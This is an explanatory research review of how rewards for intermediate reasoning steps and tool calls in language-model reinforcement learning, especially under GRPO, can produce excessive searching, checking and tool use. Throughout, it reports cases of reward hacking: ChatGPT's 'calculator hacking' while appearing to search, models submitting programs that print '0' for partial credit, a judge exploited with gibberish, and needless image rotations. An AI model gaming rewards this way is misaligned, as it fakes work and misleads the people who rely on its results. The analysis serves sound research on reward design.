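# Rewarding intermediate steps and tool use in language model training, and whether it creates drives toward those steps

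## What is a step reward, and what would count as a drive toward a step?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training. By then a model has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, and has practised following instructions on worked examples. Reinforcement learning then improves its mathematics, coding and use of tools such as web search.

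The reward in training may depend only on the outcome of an attempt, such as whether the answer is right. It may also depend on steps the model takes along the way, such as reasoning soundly, running a search, testing code or asking the user a question. After this training, models often overdo such steps. They look up things they could answer without help, recheck work that was already correct and write far more than the task needs. Rewarding the steps may have caused this excess. A stronger hypothesis is that it also gave the models a drive toward the steps themselves.

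### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then draws one. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities through a loop described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model generates responses to a batch of prompts, a reward model or a fixed rule scores them, and an optimizer slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to use tools, used 512 requests at every training step and generated four rollouts for each.

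The update raises the probabilities of the tokens in the better rollouts and lowers them in the worse ones. GRPO, a popular algorithm that Qian and colleagues used, compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The group-relative advantage measures how far a rollout's reward is above or below the group's average. The model therefore learns nothing from a high reward if every rollout gets it. Lambert points out that the rewards don't differ when the model always or never solves a problem, and many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

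The update also reinforces every step in a successful attempt equally, whether or not the step helped. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a model making hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem. The algorithm finds the attempts that reached the right answer and makes every token in them more likely, including the tokens of any wrong turn. Over many attempts, much of this noise should cancel, because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, but nothing discourages a step that is merely harmless.

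### Outcome rewards and step rewards

An outcome reward is a reward for the final result only. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek used one to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. On mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, and a simple rule checked it. The model also received an equally weighted format reward for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags, so its training did not reward outcomes alone.

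A step reward is a reward for an intermediate behaviour. The oldest widely used kind scores reasoning. A trained model, called a process reward model, reads a solution and labels each step correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1). Lambert notes that the label concerns whether the step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the model is on the right path. This matters a good deal for redundant checking, because a correct but pointless step can score as well as a decisive one.

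Qian and colleagues compared the model's tool calls with reference calls and gave credit for the tool's name, the names of its parameters and their values. They then rescaled the total to run from −3 to 3. If the reference is one call with two parameters, four points are available: one for the tool, one for the set of parameter names and one for each value. A model that gets everything right except one value earns three of the four, or 1.5 after rescaling, whereas a right-or-wrong rule would give it nothing for the call. It earns a further point if its output has the required format.

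In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a team of language-model agents works on code, and one agent, the Tester, writes tests for it. Part of the Tester's own reward depends on whether its new or edited tests run, give the same result each time and match the expected inputs and outputs.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) trains models on incomplete requests, using a judge model that applies a checklist of criteria called rubric items. At each turn before the last, the judge counts how many items the model's question addresses. The reward is 1.0 for a question that covers all of them, 0.8 for one that covers at least one but not all, −0.8 for one that covers none, and −2.0 for answering too early. A correct final answer also gets 1.0, so a question that covers only some of the items is rewarded nearly as much as a correct answer.

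A reward for a clarifying question can depend on whether the question helped, not just on whether the model asked it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify* (2026) describes a method that uses a separate model with fixed weights to measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes when the user's reply is included in the conversation than when it is deleted. A question earns roughly zero reward if the reply adds nothing. Reward designs vary widely in how closely they track a step's usefulness rather than just its occurrence.

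### Why developers pay for steps

Developers use step rewards mainly because outcome rewards carry so little information. An agent writing a machine-learning program from scratch must import libraries, load the data, build a model, train it and run it on a test set. If the reward is the finished model's performance, the agent gets zero unless every stage works. The small model in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) could struggle even to load a set of images, so the researchers gave partial credit for each stage its program reached. They tracked progress through printed messages, which a separate copy of the model inserted into the code. If the agent under training had written its own messages, it would have had an incentive to print them and skip the work.

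When almost every rollout scores zero, learning is slow because there is almost nothing to compare. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) adds that a reward given only at the end of the text often leaves the model with a poor strategy. Long rollouts make the problem worse because a single score has to cover dozens of decisions. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) assumes that outcome-only reward is too coarse for long tasks. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) includes a mild remedy for coding among its options, which is to reward a program for the share of tests it passes instead of only when it passes them all.

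Other tasks, unlike arithmetic, have no reference answer to check against. To train a model to give advice, for example, the developer has to build a reward from the prompt and the response alone. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) addresses this problem.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a trustworthy check on the final answer is hard to cheat but sparse, while a process reward model gives feedback at every step but can be biased or exploited because it is also a learned model. Karpathy recalled a training run in which the scores from a judge model suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge happened to give full marks. DeepSeek's engineers avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because they feared this kind of exploitation.

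### Three things a needless search could be

Suppose a model with a web search tool earned a small bonus for every search during training. When asked "what is 17 times 23?", it searches the web and then answers 391, which a capable model can work out unaided. All its rollouts on a question this easy end in the right answer, so they earn the same outcome reward and their total rewards differ only by the search bonus.

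Something close to this happens in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's ChatGPT, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They class it as a form of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that collects reward without doing what the reward was for. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and its rate per 100,000 replies was 11.0 in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 (about one reply in 2,800) in GPT-5.4. These rates show that the behaviour occurs, but not what sort of disposition causes it. There are at least three candidates.

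The search could be an exploited step reward, a behaviour that appears where the step earns reward and fades where the model has evidence that it earns none. The model would then be searching to collect the bonus. To do this, it must detect some sign of whether searches earn reward, and models do seem to attend to such signs. OpenAI found that over some of the reinforcement learning behind o3 and later models, the models reasoned increasingly about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen.

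*Agnostics* (2025) contains a plain example of the exploiting. The researchers gave a small model 1 point for a program that passed all its tests and 0.2 for one that ran without error but produced wrong output. Reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full solutions, and the model often submitted programs that ignored the problem, such as ones that only printed "0". It also did worse when only full solutions counted. The fading is harder to see in this case because the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so presumably little in them indicated that the 0.2 was gone.

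The search could instead be a step-level habit: a tendency to perform a step when the context resembles training, whether or not the step helps, without giving up anything else for it. The model would search because the question has the same layout and list of tools as thousands of training questions on which it searched first. In a course project at Stanford, Jason Maty trained models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. When he withdrew the calculator from a model that had trained with it throughout, about two-thirds of its rollouts still contained calculator calls. Its success rate on a single attempt was 0.036, against 0.368 for a model that had trained without the tool. This large gap does not by itself point to anything stronger than habit, because a model that never learned to do the arithmetic unaided has no better method to give up.

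Or the search could express a step-level drive, which is a tendency to look for chances to take a step, and to do worse at the task or disobey instructions in order to take it, even when the step earns no reward. A model with a drive toward searching would find reasons to search in situations with no precedent in its training, and would accept a worse result to do so.

The differences come out when the conditions change.

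| | Searching earns nothing | Searching is slow | The user forbids searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited step reward | Searches stop once the model has evidence of this | Searches continue only while the bonus outweighs the cost of delay | Searches continue only if they still pay more than disobedience costs |
| Step-level habit | Searches continue where the prompt looks like training and thin out elsewhere | Searches continue while the wait is harmless and give way to a real deadline | Searches mostly stop, with some slips and no attempts to get round the ban |
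| Step-level drive | Searches continue, in unfamiliar settings too | Searches continue past the deadline, at the expense of the answer | The model breaks the ban or looks for a way round it, such as another tool that reaches the web |

Once training is over and the weights are fixed, every search "earns nothing", but situations can still differ in whether they look to the model like ones in which searches count toward reward. Resuming training without the bonus and watching the searches decline would not settle much, because training that penalises a behaviour can reduce it whatever its source. The predictions concern what the model does before new training has corrected it.

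A habit and a drive also look alike unless searching has a downside, such as missing a deadline or disobeying an instruction. Without one, a model with either a habit or a drive will search when asked for 17 times 23 and then answer 391, and a thousand such searches are no better evidence of a drive than ten. Some needless searches will be none of the three, because the model has misjudged what it can do unaided or has taken a general instruction to cite sources too literally.

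People tend to call a model like this compulsive. The word fits if it describes only observable behaviour, meaning that the model keeps repeating a step that does not help, despite penalties or instructions to stop. A person with a compulsion usually also feels an urge and some distress at resisting it. None of the definitions above requires a model to feel anything, and counting its searches could not show whether it does.

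### Cause and kind

Two questions remain, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on the other. The first is whether step rewards cause the excess. They don't always. Qian and colleagues rewarded their model for correct tool calls, on training data that included requests best answered directly. When asked for the slope of a line perpendicular to y = 3x + 2 and offered a tool for finding the critical points of a function, the model ignored the tool and answered −1/3. An outcome reward can also cause the excess, because it reinforces any unnecessary steps that occur in successful rollouts. Answering the first question therefore requires comparing models that differ in the step reward and little else.

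The second question is what kind of disposition the excess searching is, whatever produced it. Answering it requires changing the conditions around a trained model and observing when it stops searching. A step reward might produce only a habit, and a drive, if any model has one, might have come from outcome rewards alone.

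## How does a small reward for a step change a model during training?

A step reward can cause excess steps only by changing the model's weights, and the size of the reward is a poor guide to how much they change. Under GRPO, a bonus of 0.01 points can change the weights as much as the reward for a correct answer.

### One number for a whole rollout

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the formula for the group-relative advantage as:

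advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards in the group are, so dividing by it puts every group on the same scale. For each token in the rollout, the algorithm then computes the change in the weights that would make that token more probable and multiplies that change by the advantage.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that this number is the same for every token in a rollout when the only reward arrives at the end. At any point in the rollout, the reward still to come is the final reward, and the algorithm always subtracts the same group mean from it, so the difference can't depend on the token's position.

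When every token in a rollout gets equal credit, a useless step becomes more common if it appears more often in the better rollouts than in the worse ones. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if every rollout opens with the same empty phrase, the pushes on that phrase cancel out. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its explanation of why models keep checking finished answers. In the paper's training run, successful rollouts returned to their answers more often than unsuccessful rollouts on the same problems, so the extra checking received some of the credit for success.

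A step can also become linked to reward by luck. When rewards depend only on whether a rollout is right or wrong, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong rollouts to right ones, according to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026). If two of four rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 1.73, and if it happened to contain a pointless search, the update reinforces the search with that same advantage.

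In the simplest design, a developer adds the step bonus to the outcome reward and computes one advantage from the total. The bonus then reinforces everything in a rollout with many searches, not just the searches. Mishra and colleagues describe a further distortion in tasks with many turns, where GRPO credits each turn with the rollout's total reward, including reward the model collected before that turn began. Text written after the last search therefore receives credit for searches it could not have influenced.

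### A bonus of 0.01 per call

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each tool call earns 0.01. On an easy question, the model produces four correct rollouts, which make 0, 1, 2 and 3 tool calls. Their rewards are 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, with a mean of 1.015 and a standard deviation of about 0.0112. The rollout with no calls is 0.015 below the mean, and dividing that difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of −1.34. The table compares this group with a mixed one, in which two answers are right and two are wrong.

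| Group | Answer | Tool calls | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Right | 0 | 1.00 | −1.34 | −0.015 |
| All correct | Right | 1 | 1.01 | −0.45 | −0.005 |
| All correct | Right | 2 | 1.02 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| All correct | Right | 3 | 1.03 | 1.34 | 0.015 |
| Mixed | Right | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.485 |
| Mixed | Right | 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.505 |
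| Mixed | Wrong | 1 | 0.01 | −1.02 | −0.505 |
| Mixed | Wrong | 3 | 0.03 | −0.98 | −0.485 |

In the all-correct group, the rollout that used no tool has the lowest advantage. Its advantage is lower than that of either wrong answer in the mixed group, even though its own answer was correct.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't change the advantages. With a bonus of 0.001 per call, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks tenfold along with the differences between them, so the advantages stay at −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four, which gives ±1.16 and ±0.39 in the same pattern.) A penalty of 0.01 per call would reverse the signs.

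Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, show mathematically that the size of a bonus cancels out when the bonus varies within a group of answers that otherwise all earn the same reward. The cancellation is very slightly inexact in practice because programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Gwak and Ritter used one millionth, so a bonus would have to be about that small for its size to matter.

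*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts per task, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which reward is larger. If both answers are right and one rollout made an extra tool call, the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if one answer were right and the other wrong.

In the mixed group, right answers get an advantage of about 1 and wrong answers about −1, as a developer would expect, and an extra call adds only 0.02. In the all-correct group, an extra call adds 0.89, or about 44 times as much. Unlike in the all-correct group, the size of the bonus also matters in the mixed group. If each call earned 0.5, the right answer with no calls would have an advantage of −0.45 and the wrong answer with three calls would have 0.45. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that other reward components can give a correct rollout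 a negative advantage. Keeping the bonus small avoids this reversal, but it does not reduce the advantage of extra calls in groups where every answer is right.

### When the bonus takes over

Such groups become common as training succeeds. If a model solves a task half the time and its attempts are independent, all four rollouts are right in about 6% of groups. If it solves the task 90% of the time, all four are right in about 66%. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports the same trend in actual GRPO training, where most groups eventually become almost always correct.

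When every attempt in a group is correct, the outcome rewards have no variance, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes, so the model would learn nothing from them alone. A step bonus is then the only source of differences in reward within the group. The same bonus can therefore be negligible early in training and dominant on tasks that the model has mostly mastered, which are also the tasks where it needs the tool least.

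Developers can block this by discarding groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since the bonus has the strongest effect in those groups. This works if the filter checks whether the answers are correct. If it compares total rewards instead, the bonus makes the totals unequal and the groups stay in. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty before training begins is weaker protection, since the tasks become easier as the model improves.

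The outcome reward also limits the damage the bonus can do. Suppose extra calls begin to confuse the model, and one of the four rollouts makes three calls and gets the answer wrong. That rollout has an advantage of −1.73, while the three correct ones have advantages between 0.55 and 0.60. A single failure is enough to make the outcome reward dominate the group's advantages again. On tasks the model can solve, the bonus therefore has the most influence where additional calls don't reduce accuracy. This favours harmless extra calls, which a step-level habit would explain as well as a drive would. The training has put little pressure on the model to give up correct answers in order to make more calls.

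The bonus also stops changing the model once all the rollouts make the same number of calls, because they then earn the same bonus. If the developer rewards only the first call, this happens as soon as the model always makes at least one call. If every call earns a bonus, a rollout can still earn more than the others by making one more call, up to any limit the system sets.

A small bonus is not harmful in itself. Gwak and Ritter wanted to teach a model about the differences between equally acceptable answers. They used a bonus of at most 0.05, calculated from the model's own token probabilities, and gave it only to rollouts that agreed with the group's most common answer. Training on 30 competition problems with one version of this bonus raised a small model's average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests by about two percentage points more than the same training without it. The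 division amplifies whatever the bonus measures, so a raw count of tool calls is a poor choice of measure. Gwak and Ritter also caution that the advantage alone does not determine how far the weights move, since training systems limit the size of each update and often penalise drift from the original model.

### Dropping the division

The simplest fix is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues do this in a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO because, they argue, the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, which affects how long answers grow. Standard GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, though *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) cites implementations that replace the divisor with 1.

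The last column of the table shows that an extra call is worth 0.01 in both groups, and a right answer is worth about a hundred times as much. Halving the bonus now halves its effect on training. But in an all-correct group, every update still favours more calls and nothing favours fewer. A long enough training run could therefore produce a model that calls too often, though it would take far more updates.

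Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the division in an experiment that changed little else. Language models carried out tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, and earned 10 points for completing a task. At each step the model also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and earned a small reward when its predictions became more accurate. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt.

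Many groups contained four failures, especially early on. The success reward cancels out in these groups, just as it does in all-correct ones, so only the prediction reward affected training. The agents drifted toward situations they could predict perfectly, used up all 50 permitted steps and completed no tasks. Wang tried prediction-reward coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and every run ended at 0% or 1% success, against 49.5% for a model trained without the prediction reward. When Wang removed only the division, success recovered to 51.6%. A control without the division or the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward had essentially no benefit.

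This is strong evidence that the division can turn a minor step reward into a destructive one, at least for small models in a setting with frequent failure. Some of the comparisons rest on a single training run, but the collapse recurred in eleven runs across three model sizes. Amplification alone did not cause the full collapse, which also required a reward that the model could learn to collect. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which the model could not influence, success fell to 23.4% but did not collapse completely.

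In another run, Wang gradually reduced the prediction reward to zero, but the collapse had already begun and the agent did not recover. Its continued failure after the reward was gone has a simpler explanation than a drive. An agent that never succeeds gives GRPO no successful rollouts to reinforce, so it has almost no way to relearn the task, whatever its disposition.

### Shaping rewards and the circling bicycle

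The risk of rewarding progress is much older than language models. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "reward shaping" for adding rewards to guide a learner. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

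Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for every move, gets a bonus of 3 for a move in the right direction, and gets 100 for reaching the goal. Stepping forward and then back gains it 1 point overall, so an agent that can repeat this forever collects more points than one that goes to the goal.

The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in a general form. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s that the agent can be in. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

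F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In the example above, take γ = 1 and let the potential rise by 3 with each step closer to the goal. A step forward earns 3, a step back costs 3, and a pointless loop costs the agent the 2 points of travel and gains it nothing.

This leaves the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions, unchanged. To see why, take γ = 1 again. Over a complete attempt, the potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent enters it and subtracted when the agent leaves, so only the potential of the final state minus that of the starting state remains. If the final potential is always zero, the total is −Φ(start) for every possible attempt. Every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. With γ below 1, the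 γ in the formula makes the discounted terms cancel in the same way. Klassen points out that because the shift is equal for all policies, nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal too.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than rescaling the original reward or adding a potential-based one can make a worse policy score highest in some environment. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that were not potential-based.

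A flat bonus per tool call lacks the final deduction that potential-based shaping requires. If the potential is 0.01 times the number of calls made so far, each call raises it by 0.01 and adds 0.01 to the reward, just as the bonus does. But the potential must return to zero at the end, so delivering the answer would subtract everything the model had gained from its calls. With this deduction, all four correct rollouts in the worked example would have a total reward of 1.00 and an advantage of zero.

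Without the penalty, the best policy under the training reward is to make as many calls as the system permits and then answer correctly. With a limit of ten calls, a model that makes all ten gets an extra 0.1, so it could earn more total reward than a model that makes none, even if its accuracy were nearly ten percentage points lower.

The theorem therefore offers a safe kind of step reward, but this reward has no effect in standard GRPO. When γ is 1 and each rollout receives a single advantage from its total reward, a true potential-based reward adds the same constant to every rollout, and subtracting the mean removes it. The reward can guide training only if the algorithm credits individual steps separately.

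Wang's prediction reward resembled a safe design in that it rewarded differences between successive scores, as the formula requires, and its total was tightly bounded. But the theorem requires the potential to be a fixed number for each state. Wang's potential scored the model's own predictions, so the model could change it by changing its behaviour. The algorithm also divided by the spread of the individual step rewards, which can be wide even when their total is small.

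### What the theorem leaves open

Even a step reward that satisfies the theorem can leave a model taking needless steps, because the theorem preserves the whole set of best policies, and there may be many. If tool calls are not penalised and do not make answers worse, a model that answers at once and a model that answers after three searches both earn the maximum outcome reward, so both count as best policies. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool calls increased during training that rewarded only correct answers.

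It also describes only the best policies, not how a learner reaches one. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that for certain simple learners, which store an estimated value for every action in every state, adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates throughout training as starting with different estimates. Shaping thus works like an initial bias toward certain actions, which further experience can correct. If training stops early, some of that bias remains.

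A language model is much further from the theorem's assumptions. It can't store a separate choice for every state, because the same weights produce its behaviour on all tasks, so training that makes searching more likely on one question may also make it more likely on another. Developers also stop training long before the model has found the best policy for everything it might be asked.

Suppose a developer rewards searches during the first half of training and then removes the bonus. On questions that the model now always answers correctly, the outcome reward produces an advantage of zero whether the model searches or not. The habit of searching can outlast the bonus because no later update reduces it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since a policy that makes an unnecessary search before every correct answer is still optimal if searching carries no penalty.

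## What happens when reasoning steps and tool calls are scored directly?

A flat bonus per call is the crudest kind of step reward. Most developers reward something closer to what they want, such as a correct line of reasoning or a call to the right tool, and many add rules that keep the rewards from accumulating. Models have still learned to get these rewards without improving at the task, and sometimes while getting worse at it. Some take too many steps and others too few, depending on how the training adds up the scores.

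### Rewarding each line of reasoning

Researchers began scoring steps because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. The two led to similar rates of wrong answers on grade-school problems, but getting the reasoning right required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct answers, their best method cut the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

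A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a process reward model on them. A language model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the process reward model picked one for each problem. Its pick was correct 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a scorer trained only on final answers.

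Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on the scores, so it could not adapt to the scorer's mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on the scores and can adapt to those mistakes at every update.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. Scorers that were good at picking solutions often failed to help when used as rewards, and some runs did worse than runs that rewarded only correct answers. The models could earn a high reward by repeating steps that were correct but unnecessary.

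This happens because training adds up the step scores. If each score is between 0 and 1, another step can never lower the total. Gao and colleagues tried two fixes, clipping and a difference method they call Delta. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so steps that score below the threshold lose points and the rest get zero. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The table applies these rules to three made-up solutions, with a clipping threshold of 0.5. Its last column uses each solution's lowest step score instead.

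| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Clipped | Differences | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Concise, plus three repeats | six scores of 0.9 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Concise, plus one weak step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

When step scores are summed, even the weak step adds reward. When the reward is instead the difference between consecutive scores, the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping. The total reward from any step onward then equals that step's own score, however many steps follow, so the weak step is credited with 0.4 and each step before it with 0.9. Both fixes remove the incentive to add repeats, but neither penalizes a harmless repeat, so training gives a model that already repeats itself little incentive to stop.

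*Stop Summation* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) blames most of the trouble with training on step scores on adding them up, and proposes using the lowest score instead. The scorer in the study gave high marks to certain kinds of step, and a model trained on the sum learned to produce more of them. In one failure, it wrote out its thinking about a problem and never solved it. Training on the sum collapsed almost at once, while training on the minimum reached about the same accuracy as rewarding correct answers, in roughly 30% as many updates. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems gave the best results.

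Models can exploit the minimum step score too, because a response with a single step has only one chance to score badly. Cheng and colleagues also saw models collapse into responses with one step or none.

DeepSeek's engineers gave three reasons for not using process reward models to train R1. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, whether a step is correct is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, they feared that the model being trained would exploit any learned scorer, which would then need retraining and complicate the process. They still thought process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

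### Process reward models for tool calls

Tool calls avoid the first of those problems because each call has a clear beginning and end. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a scorer for tool calls to fix a fault in outcome rewards, which penalise good calls when the final answer is wrong. In their example, a model asked to name a French nobleman's paternal grandfather sensibly searches for the man's father and finds him, but then gives the father's name as the answer.

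Their scorer counts a tool call as good only if it is necessary, meaning it makes real progress toward completing the task, and has quality, meaning the model used the tool properly. DeepSeek-R1 supplied these labels for 10,000 search rollouts, and a model with three billion parameters learned to predict them. The necessity test should prevent the padding that Gao and colleagues saw, since a redundant search ought to score close to zero.

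In GRPO, however, the scores at first had the opposite effect, and the model made fewer tool calls. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so a call that scored below average was penalised, and the model could avoid the penalty by not making the call. Ma and colleagues fixed this by comparing each rollout's first call only with other first calls, its second with other second calls, and so on. This may have helped because later calls are often harder to get right, in which case a single average would penalise long searches.

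They also gave the scores a weight of just 0.01. The gains over outcome rewards alone were modest. On seven sets of factual questions, the average rose from 46.9% to 48.6% for a seven-billion-parameter model and from 42.3% to 43.5% for a three-billion-parameter model.

Training with a process reward model can thus lead to too many steps or too few, and the scores for individual steps may have little to do with which one happens. It is therefore risky to take an excess of steps as a sign that the trained model values them, since the same scores, combined differently, could have led to too few.

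### Matching a reference call

Qian and colleagues didn't need a learned scorer, because each of their 4,000 training requests came with reference tool calls. Their formula partly guards against extra calls. The score for tool names is the number of different tools that appear in both the model's calls and the reference calls, divided by the number that appear in either.

In the earlier example of a reference call with two parameters, adding a call to an unrelated tool halves the name score and lowers the total from 3 points to 2.25. But a second call to the same tool doesn't lower the score, because the formula counts distinct names and uses the best match for each reference call. When two values for a parameter are plausible, a model could make the call twice, once with each value, and get the full 3 points if either is right.

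The formula allows this trick, but the trained models did not become heavy tool users in general. Qian and colleagues gave them a web search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining several facts. After training, searches per question fell from 1.77 to 1.32 in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and rose from 1.42 to 1.63 in a seven-billion-parameter one. Accuracy improved in both. The worst overuse came from a seven-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate 400 worked examples, without reinforcement learning. It averaged 3.71 searches per question and answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, down from 69.6% before the imitation training.

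This is good evidence that rewarding correct tool calls need not cause overuse. The evidence is limited, though, because the training data split long tasks into single turns, so no model could get more reward by adding turns.

In another experiment, they added a reward for longer reasoning. It rose in proportion to the reasoning's length, up to a maximum of 1 point at a target of 512, more than twice what the untrained model usually wrote. A second version gradually doubled the target during training. They also tried weighting format and correctness equally, and giving credit only when every detail of the tool calls matched the reference.

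The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. "Restraint" is the percentage of requests with no suitable tool on which the model did not call a tool.

| Reward | Qwen 1.5B: overall | Restraint | Qwen 3B: overall | Restraint | Llama 3B: overall | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.4 | 82.5 | 33.0 | 56.0 | 22.1 | 66.1 |
| Original | 46.2 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 84.9 | 44.1 | 62.2 |
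| Plus longer thinking | 33.2 | 4.5 | 48.9 | 71.2 | 45.0 | 63.8 |
| Plus longer thinking, rising target | 28.5 | 25.1 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 43.2 | 57.8 |
| Format weighted equally | 39.5 | 16.4 | 51.8 | 78.1 | 42.5 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing match | 36.7 | 12.2 | 51.4 | 77.8 | 36.0 | 61.9 |

The models' reasoning got longer, especially in the Qwen models, but this didn't reliably help. The smallest model's overall score fell 13 points, and it lost almost all of its restraint. The larger Qwen model lost less, and the Llama model barely changed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have amplified the length reward in groups where every rollout made the correct call.

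The last two rows are evidence against the idea that rewarding longer reasoning made the smallest model call tools compulsively. Neither design rewards length, yet under both the model also became much worse at refraining from unnecessary tool calls. This restraint seems fragile under almost any change to the reward. Even the original reward lowered it from 82.5%, although the untrained model's score was high partly because it tended not to call tools at all. It also failed to call one in more than half of the cases where a tool was relevant.

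The all-or-nothing row also complicates the idea that finer step rewards produce more needless calls. Both Qwen models were much better at avoiding needless calls when trained with the most detailed partial credit than with the coarsest. Qian and colleagues attribute the benefit of detail to a richer learning signal.

### Bonuses for required tools

Models that edit images provide a stronger example of exploitation. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about pictures that might be sideways, mirrored or too small to read. The models write code to rotate, flip or crop the picture before answering.

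Each training picture came with a list of required tools. If the list had two tools, the model earned half a point for the first correct use of each, so the complete list was worth 1 point, the same as a correct answer. For crops, the bonus depended on how well the cropped area overlapped the target, and the model earned more only by improving on its best crop so far.

Giving a bonus only once, or only for improvement, is a sensible way to stop a model from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, but it didn't prevent unnecessary tool calls. Guo and colleagues describe models that kept cropping for tiny gains in overlap after the answer was clear, and models that rotated pictures that were already upright. Some tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn, which guarantees finding the required one without working out which it is.

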